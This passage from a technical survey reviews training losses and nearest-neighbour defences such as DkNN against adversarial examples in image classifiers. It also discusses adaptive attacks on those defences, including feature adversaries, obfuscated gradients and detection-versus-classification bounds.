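Most of the defences described so far search feature spaces learned through ordinary training, which trains a network only to label clean images correctly. This does not directly control which images become neighbours in the middle layers, or where an attacked image ends up, so some researchers change the training. DkNN detected attacks better when Mizrahi and colleagues first trained small extra networks to separate the classes at each layer, which hints that this approach helps.

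*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that ordinary training can leave an image's neighbours vulnerable to attack. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears when training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly. In the last hidden layer, the feature vectors of each class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out at equal angles. When Su and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD, the feature vectors jumped from the cluster of the true class to a position close in angle to the centre of another, although random noise barely disturbed them. A search by cosine similarity at that layer would mostly return neighbours that support the wrong label, even though the tight, separate clusters look ideal for such a search.

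Tight clusters make neighbours agree, but they can still agree on the wrong class. Two papers propose opposite alternatives. In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, Frosst, Papernot (a co-inventor of DkNN) and Hinton (2019) mix the classes together in the hidden layers so that unusual inputs stand out. In *ASK*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) pull attacked images towards their own class and away from the others.

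### The soft nearest-neighbour loss

Frosst and colleagues call the mixing of classes entanglement, and they measure it with the soft nearest-neighbour loss. For each image i in a batch of b images, imagine drawing one of the other images at random as its neighbour, with closer images more likely to be drawn. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the neighbour has the same label, averaged over the batch:

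ℓ = −(1/b) Σ_i log [ Σ_{j≠i, y_j=y_i} exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖²/T) ].

Here x_i is the feature vector of image i at some layer, y_i is its label, and T is the temperature, which controls how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. The table shows the loss for one image, called the anchor, with only two possible neighbours.

| Squared distance to same-class image | Squared distance to other-class image | T | Probability of a same-class neighbour | Loss |
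|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the probability is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴) = 0.95, so the loss, its negative logarithm, is 0.05. When both images are equally close, each has a probability of 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. The last row has the same distances as the first but a higher temperature, which makes the two images count almost equally.

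Frosst and colleagues avoid choosing a temperature by using the lowest loss that any temperature gives, which they approximate by gradient descent. A very low temperature gives a low loss for anchors whose closest neighbour has the right label but a high loss for the others, so the best temperature is a compromise.

The loss can be low even when a class forms several clusters far apart, as long as each cluster contains only that class.

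### Mixing the classes in the hidden layers

It would seem natural to minimise this loss, since a low value means that neighbours predict the label well. Frosst and colleagues instead maximise it in the hidden layers while minimising the usual classification error. Their training objective is

cross-entropy + α Σ ℓ(layer), with α < 0,

where cross-entropy is the standard classification loss and the sum covers the hidden layers. The two terms pull in different directions. The network still has to separate the classes by its final output, but until then it gets a bonus for placing images of different classes close together.

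Frosst and colleagues got the idea of encouraging entanglement in the earlier layers partly from watching an ordinary network learn. In the last block of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, entanglement at first fell in every layer. It then rose again in all but the final one, which suggests that the earlier layers were learning features that several classes share.

They also expect mixed layers to make unusual inputs easier to detect. Suppose a layer sorts images into pure clusters, so that all 75 nearest neighbours of an ordinary cat image are cats. If an attacked image of a dog lands in the cat cluster, its 75 neighbours are also cats, and DkNN can't detect the attack. Now suppose the layer groups images by pose or colour as well as by class, and an ordinary cat has about 40 cat neighbours. An attacked dog that the network classifies as a cat may resemble the cats in only some respects and have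 only ten cat neighbours. DkNN can detect this because ten is unusually low compared with its calibration set. This argument assumes that an attack on the network's output does not also reproduce the normal mixture of neighbours.

Mixing raised average accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 99.2% on MNIST, from 90.3% to 91.1% on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and from 89.7% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the best run improved from 87.6% to 88.8%. The paper's SVHN averages are probably a misprint, because they are higher than the best runs and match the CIFAR-10 averages. An automated search over positive and negative values of α on CIFAR-10 also selected large negative values. The networks used no other method to prevent overfitting, so the gains might be smaller in a network that already used one.

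To test the effect on DkNN, Frosst and colleagues attacked ordinary and entangled networks with FGSM and BIM at budgets from 0.01 to 0.5, and plotted average credibility against accuracy at each budget. As the attacks grew stronger, credibility followed accuracy more closely in the entangled networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. The results do not show how well credibility separates right from wrong predictions at a single budget, and a defender needs that separation to reject individual images. The attacks also targeted the classifier's output, not the neighbours.

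The choice of loss seems to matter. Like the soft nearest-neighbour loss, the triplet loss compares distances within and between classes, but for each anchor it uses only one example from the same class and one from another. Maximising the triplet loss on MNIST did not bring credibility closer to accuracy. In a two-dimensional test, maximising it packed the points around a circle, while maximising the soft nearest-neighbour loss spread them out.

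Entanglement also made attacks transfer less well. Ordinary networks kept high accuracy on all three datasets when tested on adversarial examples built on an entangled network, and entangled networks were less affected by examples built on other networks. This is probably because different entangled networks have less similar gradients than ordinary networks, whose gradients form matching clusters. The reduced transfer makes black-box attacks harder, but a white-box attacker can still follow the network's own gradient.

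Frosst and colleagues claim only that entangled features help distinguish outliers from real data, not that they provide robustness to adversarial examples. To check whether mixing the classes conflicts with robustness, they measured the loss in an adversarially trained MNIST network.

| Layer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 1.39 | 2.21 |
| Second convolutional layer | 0.75 | 1.97 |
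| Fully connected layer | 1.75 | 0.46 |
| Output scores | 0.13 | 0.21 |

With ten equally common classes, complete mixing gives a loss of about 2.3, so adversarial training left the convolutional layers close to fully mixed. The training did not aim for this mixing, which suggests that entanglement and robustness are compatible. But the fully connected layer became much less mixed. The measurement also used a fixed temperature of 100, which makes it sensitive to the scale of the feature vectors. If adversarial training shrank the vectors, the loss would rise even if their arrangement stayed the same.

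### Pulling attacked images towards their own class

The opposite proposal starts from the observation that an attack moves an image's features towards the wrong class, so training should move them back. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, did this by adding a triplet loss to adversarial training:

max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + margin).

Here a is an attacked image, p is a clean image of the same class, n is a clean image of another class, and D is the distance between their feature vectors. The loss is zero once a is closer to p than to n by at least the margin.

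The choice of n strongly affects robustness. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD with 20 random restarts was 45.2% with adversarial training alone. Adding the loss raised it to 45.6% when n was a random image of another class, and to 50.0% when n was the closest such image in the batch. A random image is usually too far away for the loss to have much effect.

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to the neighbours that DkNN uses. Their adversarial soft kNN loss, or ASK loss, compares an attacked image x′ with K images from each class. If X⁺ contains those from the correct class y and X_c those from another class c, the loss at one layer is

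L = −log [ S(x′, X⁺) / (S(x′, X⁺) + Σ_{c≠y} S(x′, X_c)) ],

averaged over the images. For training, the similarity S to a set of images is

S(x′, X) = Σ_k exp(cos(f(x′), f(x_k))/τ),

where f gives the feature vector at that layer and τ is a temperature. For example, take two classes with one stored image each and τ = 0.1. If x′ has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to its own class and 0.8 to the other, the loss is 0.31. If the attacker reverses the two similarities, it rises to 1.31.

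The ASK loss has almost the same formula as the soft nearest-neighbour loss. Both take the negative logarithm of the ratio of same-class similarity to total similarity. The main differences are that the ASK loss is computed for attacked images and that Wang and colleagues train the network to minimise it.

They support the loss with a result from information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. With C classes, the mutual information between the attacked image and the images from its own class satisfies

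MI(X⁺, x′) ≥ log(C − 1) − L.

With ten classes, log(C − 1) is 2.2, so a loss of 0.5 means the attacked image still carries at least 1.7 units of information about its class's images. An attacker who removed all this information would raise the loss to at least 2.2. Training to lower the loss therefore raises the minimum amount of information that remains after the attack. The proof uses an approximation that improves as the number of classes grows, and it treats the images from other classes as random draws. More importantly, the bound uses the loss under a particular attack, and a stronger attack could raise that loss and weaken the bound. The bound is therefore a reason to choose this loss, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy.

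The resulting defence, ASK-Defense, extends adversarial training. For each batch of images, it repeats three steps:

1. It generates one set of attacked images that maximise the cross-entropy, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. It generates a second set that maximise the ASK loss at the chosen layer.
3. It updates the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy on the first set plus λ times the ASK loss on the second.

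If λ is zero, this is plain adversarial training. Wang and colleagues set λ to 1 and applied the ASK loss to the fourth of VGG16's five convolutional blocks. They report that this also protected the third block, whereas applying it to the third did not protect the fourth.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. In the first three rows, DkNN classifies images attacked with ASK-Attack, which maximises the ASK loss. The last row shows the accuracy of the network's own output under PGD.

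| What classifies the image | Adversarial training | With soft nearest-neighbour loss added | ASK-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours at block 3 | 35.1% | 38.3% | 42.7% |
| Neighbours at block 4 | 36.7% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| Neighbours at both blocks | 41.0% | 41.9% | 45.9% |
| Network output, under PGD | 31.7% | 30.9% | 40.4% |

ASK-Defense is the most accurate in every row, though at block 4 it leads the soft nearest-neighbour loss by only 1.9 points. The attack seems to have been close to full strength, since raising its steps from 20 to 100 lowered the 43.6% accuracy only to 42.9%. ASK-Defense was also the most accurate against two earlier attacks on the neighbours. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, its gains over adversarial training were smaller for classification by neighbours (1.3 to 3.9 points) but larger for the network's own output (10.3 points).

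However, the baseline is weak. Wang and colleagues trained it against a budget of 4/255 and tested it at 8/255, where its output was only 31.7% accurate under PGD. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) reports 51.3% under PGD at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training. The networks differ, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about how much the ASK loss would add to a stronger baseline. Wang and colleagues also combined the ASK loss with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. At 8/255, this raised accuracy by 6.3 points at block 4 but by only 0.7 points at block 3.

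### Searching one layer of a robust network

A simpler option is to train a robust network by any method and then run an ordinary kNN search on one of its layers. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) froze the network's weights after training, stored the features of all the training images, and classified each new input by its 75 nearest neighbours in Euclidean distance. They compared many kinds of training on MNIST, always searching the third convolutional layer. For each, they measured the average ℓ2 perturbation an attack on the neighbours needed to change the prediction.

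They also used two measurements to explain the results. One is LID, which is low when neighbours cluster densely. The other is sensitivity, the largest factor by which a tiny pixel change can grow by the time it reaches the layer. (Formally, this is the spectral norm of the Jacobian matrix.)

| Features searched | Clean accuracy | Mean ℓ2 change needed | LID | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 94.6% | 3.14 | 12.9 | 1 |
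| Ordinary network | 98.7% | 2.11 | 8.5 | 26.2 |
| Network trained to separate classes | 99.4% | 1.71 | 7.0 | 37.8 |
| Autoencoder | 95.1% | 3.07 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| Adversarially trained network (ℓ2) | 97.3% | 3.04 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

The model in the third row was trained with the soft nearest-neighbour loss, but with the opposite sign to the one Frosst and colleagues used, so the loss separates the classes instead of mixing them. This model has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robustness in the table. Neighbours in its feature space cluster densely, but a small pixel change can move an image a long way among them.

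An autoencoder learns to compress an image and rebuild it, without using labels. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest that its features are hard to attack because they have to preserve the whole image, not just the details that distinguish classes. This cannot be the full explanation, because a variational autoencoder also rebuilds images and was almost as insensitive to pixel changes, yet attacking it took a change of only 2.09.

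The adversarially trained network has the best balance, with low sensitivity, dense neighbours and fairly high accuracy. Neighbour search raised its clean accuracy from 94.7% to 97.3%. Sitawarin and Wagner suspect that images of the same class share the features that survive an attack.

These averages are only as reliable as the attack that produced them. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks first appeared very robust to a gradient attack, probably because its gradients were uninformative. The gradient-free Boundary attack then fooled it with a mean change of only about 2.0 on the first hundred images.

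On CIFAR-10, the features made far more difference. The attack needed an average change of 2.30 when the search used an adversarially trained ResNet, but only 0.14 when it used an ordinary one. Fooling the adversarially trained network without a search took an average change of 1.24, though this was measured with a different attack. Sitawarin and Wagner left out most of the unsupervised features that had done well on MNIST because they gave such low accuracy on CIFAR-10.

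They also show how training can produce a guarantee. Suppose a network never increases the distance between two inputs, so that changing an image by ‖δ‖ moves its feature vector by at most ‖δ‖. Let d₁ be the distance from the image's features to the nearest stored example of the correct class and d₂ the distance to the nearest example of any other class. The change can increase d₁ by at most ‖δ‖ and reduce d₂ by at most ‖δ‖. A search for the single nearest neighbour therefore keeps the correct label as long as

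‖δ‖ < (d₂ − d₁)/2.

If d₁ is 3 and d₂ is 5, no change smaller than 1 can succeed. Sitawarin and Wagner trained an autoencoder of this kind on MNIST, with an extra term that pushed images of different classes apart. With features from the first layer, the defence was 97.0% accurate on clean images, and for 80% of test images it guaranteed that no change smaller than 0.5 would alter the prediction. The same rule on raw pixels gave this guarantee for 81% of test images, with 96.8% clean accuracy, so training the features did not improve the guarantee. Deeper layers did worse because the network compressed the distances between classes. *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (2020) also links distance-based training to robustness guarantees, using a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest cluster.

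### Do the two recipes conflict?

Frosst and colleagues want attacked images to look unusual so that DkNN can reject them, while Wang and colleagues want them to keep the right neighbours so that DkNN can classify them correctly. One network can meet both aims if attacked images that stay in their own class keep the right neighbours and those that move into another class still look different from its normal images. Mao and colleagues found some evidence for this combination. In their plots, misclassified images lay near the centre of the wrong class in an undefended network but at its edge in a network trained with their method, and the training improved detection AUC by up to 6%.

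The recipes conflict when applied to the same layer, because one rewards placing different classes close together and the other penalises it. The evidence on which direction is better is mixed. Wang and colleagues describe the soft nearest-neighbour loss in their comparison as the regulariser proposed by Frosst and colleagues, which would mean that they maximised it. If so, mixing the classes raised accuracy under ASK-Attack by 5.0 points at block 4, while pulling attacked images towards their own class raised it by 6.9. Sitawarin and Wagner tried both directions and reported only the version that separates the classes, because it gave the best results, but even that version was less robust than an ordinary network.

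A more likely explanation is that robustness depends less on how separate the classes are than on how far an attack can move an image among them. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) defines a robust feature as one that predicts the label and changes little under any perturbation within the budget. Minimising or maximising the soft nearest-neighbour loss on clean images directly changes only how the classes are arranged. ASK-Defense and Mao and colleagues' triplet loss also train on attacked images, so they address how much the features change under attack.

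Su and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. Ordinary training produced tight clusters that attacks could easily cross. Adversarial training also produced clusters, though they were somewhat looser for attacked images. The clusters of clean and attacked training images lined up, and assigning images to the nearest class centre was robust. TRADES produced robust networks without tight clusters. Clustering is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. *CÆNL* (2026), which proposes another way to control how features cluster during training, draws the same conclusion from these experiments and treats robustness as something to test separately.

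### Newer losses for robust neighbourhoods

Most of the newer methods pull attacked images towards their own class. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) applies a contrastive loss to networks trained on distilled datasets (small synthetic sets that replace much larger ones). The loss keeps attacked images close to their clean versions and pushes them away from the nearest images of other classes, much as Mao and colleagues' method did. Wang, Nayyem and Rakin (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning*, report gains on CIFAR-100 from clustering the classes, but they measured those gains against FGSM, a weak attack.

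Singh and colleagues argue that even adversarially trained networks place images too close to other classes. As part of their evidence, they plot each digit's neighbours in an MNIST network, and these come almost entirely from one other class. But they searched only among images of other classes, so the plot cannot show whether images of the same class were closer.

Their method finds the nearest example of another class, using the network's output scores as the feature vector, and is meant to remove what the two examples have in common. If z is the image's vector of scores and z* is the neighbour's, the corrected vector is

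z̃ = z − λ (⟨z, z*⟩/‖z‖²) z.

This formula only rescales z. Removing the part of z that points towards the neighbour would require subtracting a multiple of z*. Singh and colleagues set λ to 0.001, so if the two vectors are nearly equal, the correction shrinks z by about 0.1%. They report 49.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 47.5% for the method they built on and 50.5% for the best competitor. It is hard to see how such a small rescaling could separate the classes, so the gain is weak evidence that removing neighbours' influence helps.

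Deep metric learning trains a network so that distances between its feature vectors reflect similarity, which should make its neighbours trustworthy. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (Ke, 2025) shows that these networks are also vulnerable. Ke distinguishes between comparing an input with fixed, stored examples, where the attacker controls only one of the two vectors in each comparison, and clustering a set of new inputs, where the attacker may control both. Adapted versions of adversarial training did not protect clustering well, and Ke had to train several networks together to get much better results. Neighbour-based defences usually compare inputs with stored examples, which is the easier case, but a defence that added submitted images to its database would lose that advantage.

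In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) measured directly whether training keeps neighbours stable. They trained 48 small MNIST networks and recorded how often an attacked image still had its own clean version among its ten nearest neighbours. Networks trained against an ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy under that attack, but had the least stable neighbours of the adversarially trained networks. At the largest budget, only 30% of attacked images kept their clean version among the ten, averaged over three kinds of attack.

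Much of this disagreement comes from testing each network against a different attack. The ℓ∞ attack in these experiments scales the gradient so that only the most sensitive pixel changes by the full budget, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by that amount. At the same nominal budget, FGSM reduced an undefended network's accuracy by 23.2 percentage points and the ℓ∞ attack reduced it by only 5.5. Under FGSM at the largest budget, networks trained against FGSM lost 32.6 points and those trained against the ℓ∞ attack lost 72.1. Features also moved less in the FGSM-trained networks, so accuracy and stability both favoured FGSM training. The two measures still differed on the size of the benefit. Compared with no defence, ℓ∞ training reduced the movement in feature space by more than a quarter but the loss of accuracy by only about a sixth. All the attacks took a single step, and Ismalej and colleagues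 measured neighbours in a three-dimensional map of the features, so stronger attacks or the full feature space could give different results.

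## The case against: an attacker who can fool the network can choose its neighbours

Nearly all the defences described so far rely on the input's feature vector, which a neural network computes from pixels that the attacker can change. Sceptics argue that this undermines the whole approach. Adversarial examples exist because a small, well-chosen change to the pixels can cause a large change in a network's output. A feature vector is the output of an earlier layer, so a similar change should be able to move it close to the vectors of another class. Even an exact search would then return neighbours from the wrong class.

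The attacker can do this without differentiating the vote. It is enough to pick a guide sample g, an image from the class the attacker wants, and solve

minimise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(g)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where φ gives the feature vector at the layer that the defence searches. This objective has an ordinary gradient, and it contains no vote, no k and no search index. Suppose the two vectors end up a distance η apart. By the triangle inequality, the attacked image and the guide then differ by at most η in their distance to any stored image. If the guide's fifth neighbour is at distance 3.0 and its sixth at 3.4, any η below 0.2 gives the attacked image the same five nearest neighbours as the guide. The attacker can often manage with less, because different neighbours with the same labels produce the same vote.

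### Feature adversaries

Sabour, Cao and colleagues solved this problem in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015), more than two years before DkNN appeared. They called the altered images feature adversaries. In most experiments, they changed each pixel by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale and matched the guide image's 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, a standard ImageNet network. They could see no trace of the guide in the altered images.

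The objective doesn't include class labels, but optimising it still changed the predicted ones. For 100 random pairs of images, CaffeNet never gave the altered image its original label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. Sabour and colleagues also compared each altered image's three nearest neighbours with those of its guide, excluding the guide itself.

| Network | Training data | All three neighbours shared | At least two shared |
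|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 71% | 95% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 72% | 97% |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 87% | 100% |
| VGG CNN-S | ImageNet | 84% | 100% |
| AlexNet | Places205 (scenes) | 91% | 100% |
| AlexNet | Both | 85% | 100% |

A defence that searched only these layers would therefore have found almost the same neighbours for the altered image as for the guide.

They also tested whether feature adversaries stand out from the images around them. For each guide, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to 15 nearby images, and the altered image matched it about as well as a normal neighbour. Images from the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which targets the label, fitted their surroundings much less well. A detector that learns to recognise oddly placed feature vectors may therefore rely on a property of label attacks that feature attacks don't share.

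A weak attack could miss this vulnerability. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the original image, the altered image's distance from the guide never fell below 80% of its starting value. The full attack cut the distance to 50% or less, even at the second convolutional layer, though the early layers needed larger perturbation limits.

### Detectors that inspect hidden layers

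When a network has a detector, an attacker must fool the network with an image that also looks normal to the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them with full knowledge of the defence. Five made the network no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

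Three of the detectors inspected hidden layers. One was a second neural network that took the output of an early layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier as input. It caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM, but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner images, with a false positive rate of 28%, even though those images were not designed to evade it. Fooling the classifier and detector together raised the average ℓ2 change needed from 0.169 to 0.227, which was still too small to see. Another detector applied a chain of simple classifiers to the convolutional layers. To catch ordinary Carlini-Wagner images, it had to reject more than 90% of normal images.

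The third is the closest to a neighbour search. It measures how densely the training images of the predicted class t surround the input in the last hidden layer:

KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ_{s∈X_t} exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖²/σ²).

Nearby images contribute most to the sum, and Carlini and Wagner describe the method as effectively a kNN classifier on a network's features. On CIFAR-10 it failed without any adaptive attack, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. On MNIST it did detect ordinary attacks, so they added a term to their usual objective:

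minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · [ℓ(x′) + max(−log KDE(x′) − τ, 0)].

Here ℓ falls as the network's output moves towards the wrong label. The attack sets τ to the median value of −log KDE for training images, so the new term reaches zero once the attacked image lies in a denser region than half of them. The attack beat the detector on MNIST, but the detector nearly doubled the average ℓ2 change needed, from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice it.

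### Hidden gradients

A defence can also seem robust because the attack used to test it had no useful gradient to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this problem obfuscated gradients and describe three causes: an operation may have no gradient or a misleading one, the defence may use randomness, or a very long computation may make the gradient vanish or explode.

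Neighbour search is an example of the first cause. The distances to the current k neighbours have gradients, but these show only how to move towards or away from those images, not which other images would be better neighbours for the attacker. Athalye and colleagues identified this as the reason a gradient attack had failed against LID, and they evaded LID with high-confidence adversarial examples they built without taking LID into account.

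Their general remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence but substitutes a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. For example, if a defence cleans up an image without changing it much, the attacker can ignore that step when computing the gradient. For randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

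Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The broken defences included total variation minimisation and image quilting, the two that beat Dubey and colleagues' method in the black-box setting. A white-box attack reduced their accuracy to zero at a normalised ℓ2 distance of 0.01, a sixth of the distance Dubey and colleagues used.

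The partially broken defence, Defense-GAN, replaces the input with the closest image that a generative model can produce. On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images that needed only about 1.5 times the usual change. A perfect projection would leave these examples unaltered, so they are direct evidence against the hypothesis that projecting onto the image manifold removes attacks. The real defence projects imperfectly and did better, keeping 55% accuracy under attack.

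Warning signs of a hidden gradient include one-step attacks beating iterative ones, black-box attacks beating white-box ones, and attacks failing even with no limit on perturbation size. Sitawarin and Wagner saw the second sign when the gradient-free Boundary attack fooled a network that had resisted their gradient attack.

### What counts as a fair test

By 2020 nearly all papers proposing new defences included an adaptive attack, but these attacks were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, though they did not always reduce accuracy to zero. Their attacks used existing tools and were simpler than those in the original papers.

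Tramèr and colleagues mainly advise attackers to choose an objective where any increase brings the attack closer to success. Extra terms are a risk because the attack may optimise the wrong one. An attack should target the parts of the defence that matter most, and its designers should check that more steps and restarts don't improve it much. BPDA works only if the defence is already almost differentiable. They conclude that people must design each adaptive attack by hand, because anyone can build a weak defence that stops a particular known attack.

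They do recommend feature adversaries as a way around many detectors. One of the 13 defences checked how an image's class scores changed when it added random noise, and its designers reported catching 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. PGD images had given themselves away by being unusually confident, and Carlini-Wagner images by being unusually close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead copied the class scores of a normal image from another class:

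minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²,

where z gives the class scores and x_t is the normal image. The detector caught at most 17% of these attacks, and none after they also averaged over the noise. The attacked images had normal confidence because the attack had copied it from a normal image. The same approach should work against neighbour statistics, provided that the attacker can match the layers from which the detector computes them.

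### Detection is almost as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, challenges the idea that detection is the easier task. Suppose a detector labels a clean image x correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance ε of it. Tramèr's theorem turns this detector into a classifier that needs no rejection option and is robust up to ε/2. Given an attacked image x̂, the classifier takes two steps:

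1. It runs the detector on x̂ and outputs the label if the detector accepts the image.
2. Otherwise, it looks for any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and outputs the label of x′.

The second step always finds a point, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. Any x′ that it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must label it correctly. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

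A detector's results therefore imply a robust classification accuracy, which Tramèr compared with that of the best classifiers available. For most detectors, he estimated this accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the error rate on clean images from 100%. For JTLA on CIFAR-10, this gives 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. The table shows four results for detectors discussed earlier.

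| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget ε | Accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (ℓ2) | at least 99% | 72% |
| JTLA | MNIST | 8.9 (ℓ2) | at least 74% | 0% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (ℓ2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 81% | 59% |

The MNIST result for JTLA cannot reflect true robustness, because a budget of 8.9 exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors in the survey implied classifiers far better than any known. Tramèr thinks it more likely that the designers tested against attacks that were too weak than that they had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification.

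The theorem does not prove that these detectors fail. Its construction is impractical because the classifier's second step requires searching all the images within ε/2 of the input, which is not feasible when the detector is a deep network. The theorem casts doubt on the detectors only if unlimited computation would not make robust classification much easier. Tramèr does not prove this, but notes that the construction uses no extra training data, and that a lack of data seems to limit current robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. The argument also doesn't apply if a designer claims only to catch particular known attacks.

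Detection still has an advantage because it can handle perturbations twice as large as classification can. Among defences with mathematical guarantees on CIFAR-10, a classifier achieved 39% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 and a detector 37% at up to 8/255, almost exactly what one would expect from the theorem.

### What defenders can answer

Sabour and colleagues matched one layer at a time, while DkNN searches for neighbours in every layer. The measurements by Sabour and colleagues suggest that the early layers are much harder to match. The table shows the remaining distance between the altered image and the guide, as a share of the original distance, for each CaffeNet layer they targeted.

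| Largest pixel change (0–255 scale) | Second convolutional layer | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 32% |
| 10 | 66% | 12% |
| 15 | 57% | 7% |
| 25 | 45% | 5% |

In a simple chain of layers, each layer's output determines all the later ones. An attacker who matched an early layer exactly would match every later layer too, though a partial match doesn't guarantee this. The earliest layers are therefore the main obstacle. But the attacker may not need a close match there, since even clean images have neighbours from several classes in the early layers. DkNN also adds up the votes from all layers, so a large majority in the later layers can outweigh the votes from the others.

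Defenders can also keep the database secret. Athalye and colleagues think a realistic attacker should at least know the network's architecture and training algorithm and be able to submit queries, but the images could still be secret. The feature attack needs only one guide image, though, and any photograph of the right class might do. Carlini and Wagner gave the density detector 95% of the MNIST training data and built their attack with the other 5%, and the attack did not need to change images any more than before. But both sets came from MNIST, so the result may not hold for a private collection of very different images.

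The sceptical argument also does not establish how large a change the attacker needs. With no limit on the change, the attacker can always succeed by replacing the image with the guide. If the network magnifies pixel changes by a factor of at most L, moving the features a distance D takes a pixel change of at least D/L. The argument gives no value for L, which depends on the network, the layer and the training. Sabour and colleagues' attack did not always work on handwritten digits and low-resolution images. In some cases they had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible.

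Adversarial training makes it much harder for an attacker to match another image's features. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) lists it among the few defences that have kept any advantage under adaptive testing. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues altered images to try to match a guide image's features in the last hidden layer of two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. In the ordinary network, they could come close while barely changing the image. In the adversarially trained one, they needed changes much larger than those used in training. When they removed the limit on changes, the altered images came to look like the guide, so a person would also have seen the guide's class in them.

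## Can a small perturbation change the neighbours at every layer?

DkNN should be harder to attack than a defence that searches a single late layer, because its prediction counts neighbours from every layer. Papernot and McDaniel tested this with one attack of their own. Three other groups have since built attacks that change the predictions of neighbour searches much more often.

### Matching one guide sample at the first layer

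Papernot and McDaniel used a feature adversary, which moves an image's representation towards that of a guide sample. They attacked the first convolutional layer because an exact match there would carry through to all later layers. They chose as the guide the image from another class whose first-layer representation was closest to the input's, which keeps the necessary change small. They also gave the attacker access to the training set, as a worst case.

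The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1, with pixels measured from 0 to 1. Papernot and McDaniel dispute that the SVHN result is a plain failure of the defence. They write that the successful images had become ambiguous or had come to show the digit that DkNN predicted, so a person might give the same answer. They argue that an attacker who copies the guide's first-layer representation ends up drawing parts of the guide. They support this with a grid of attacked images for each dataset, but they did not ask people to label the images.

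The MNIST result looks better for DkNN, but it shows robustness only if no other attack does much better within the same budget.

### Winning the vote without a match

Sitawarin and Wagner objected that matching a guide sample is stricter than necessary, because the attacker only needs enough of the neighbours to come from the wrong class. Suppose an attack on the MNIST network fails completely at the first of the four layers, where all 75 neighbours keep the correct label. If the other neighbours all come from either the correct class or a single wrong class, the attack still succeeds when 151 of the remaining 225, about two thirds, come from the wrong class.

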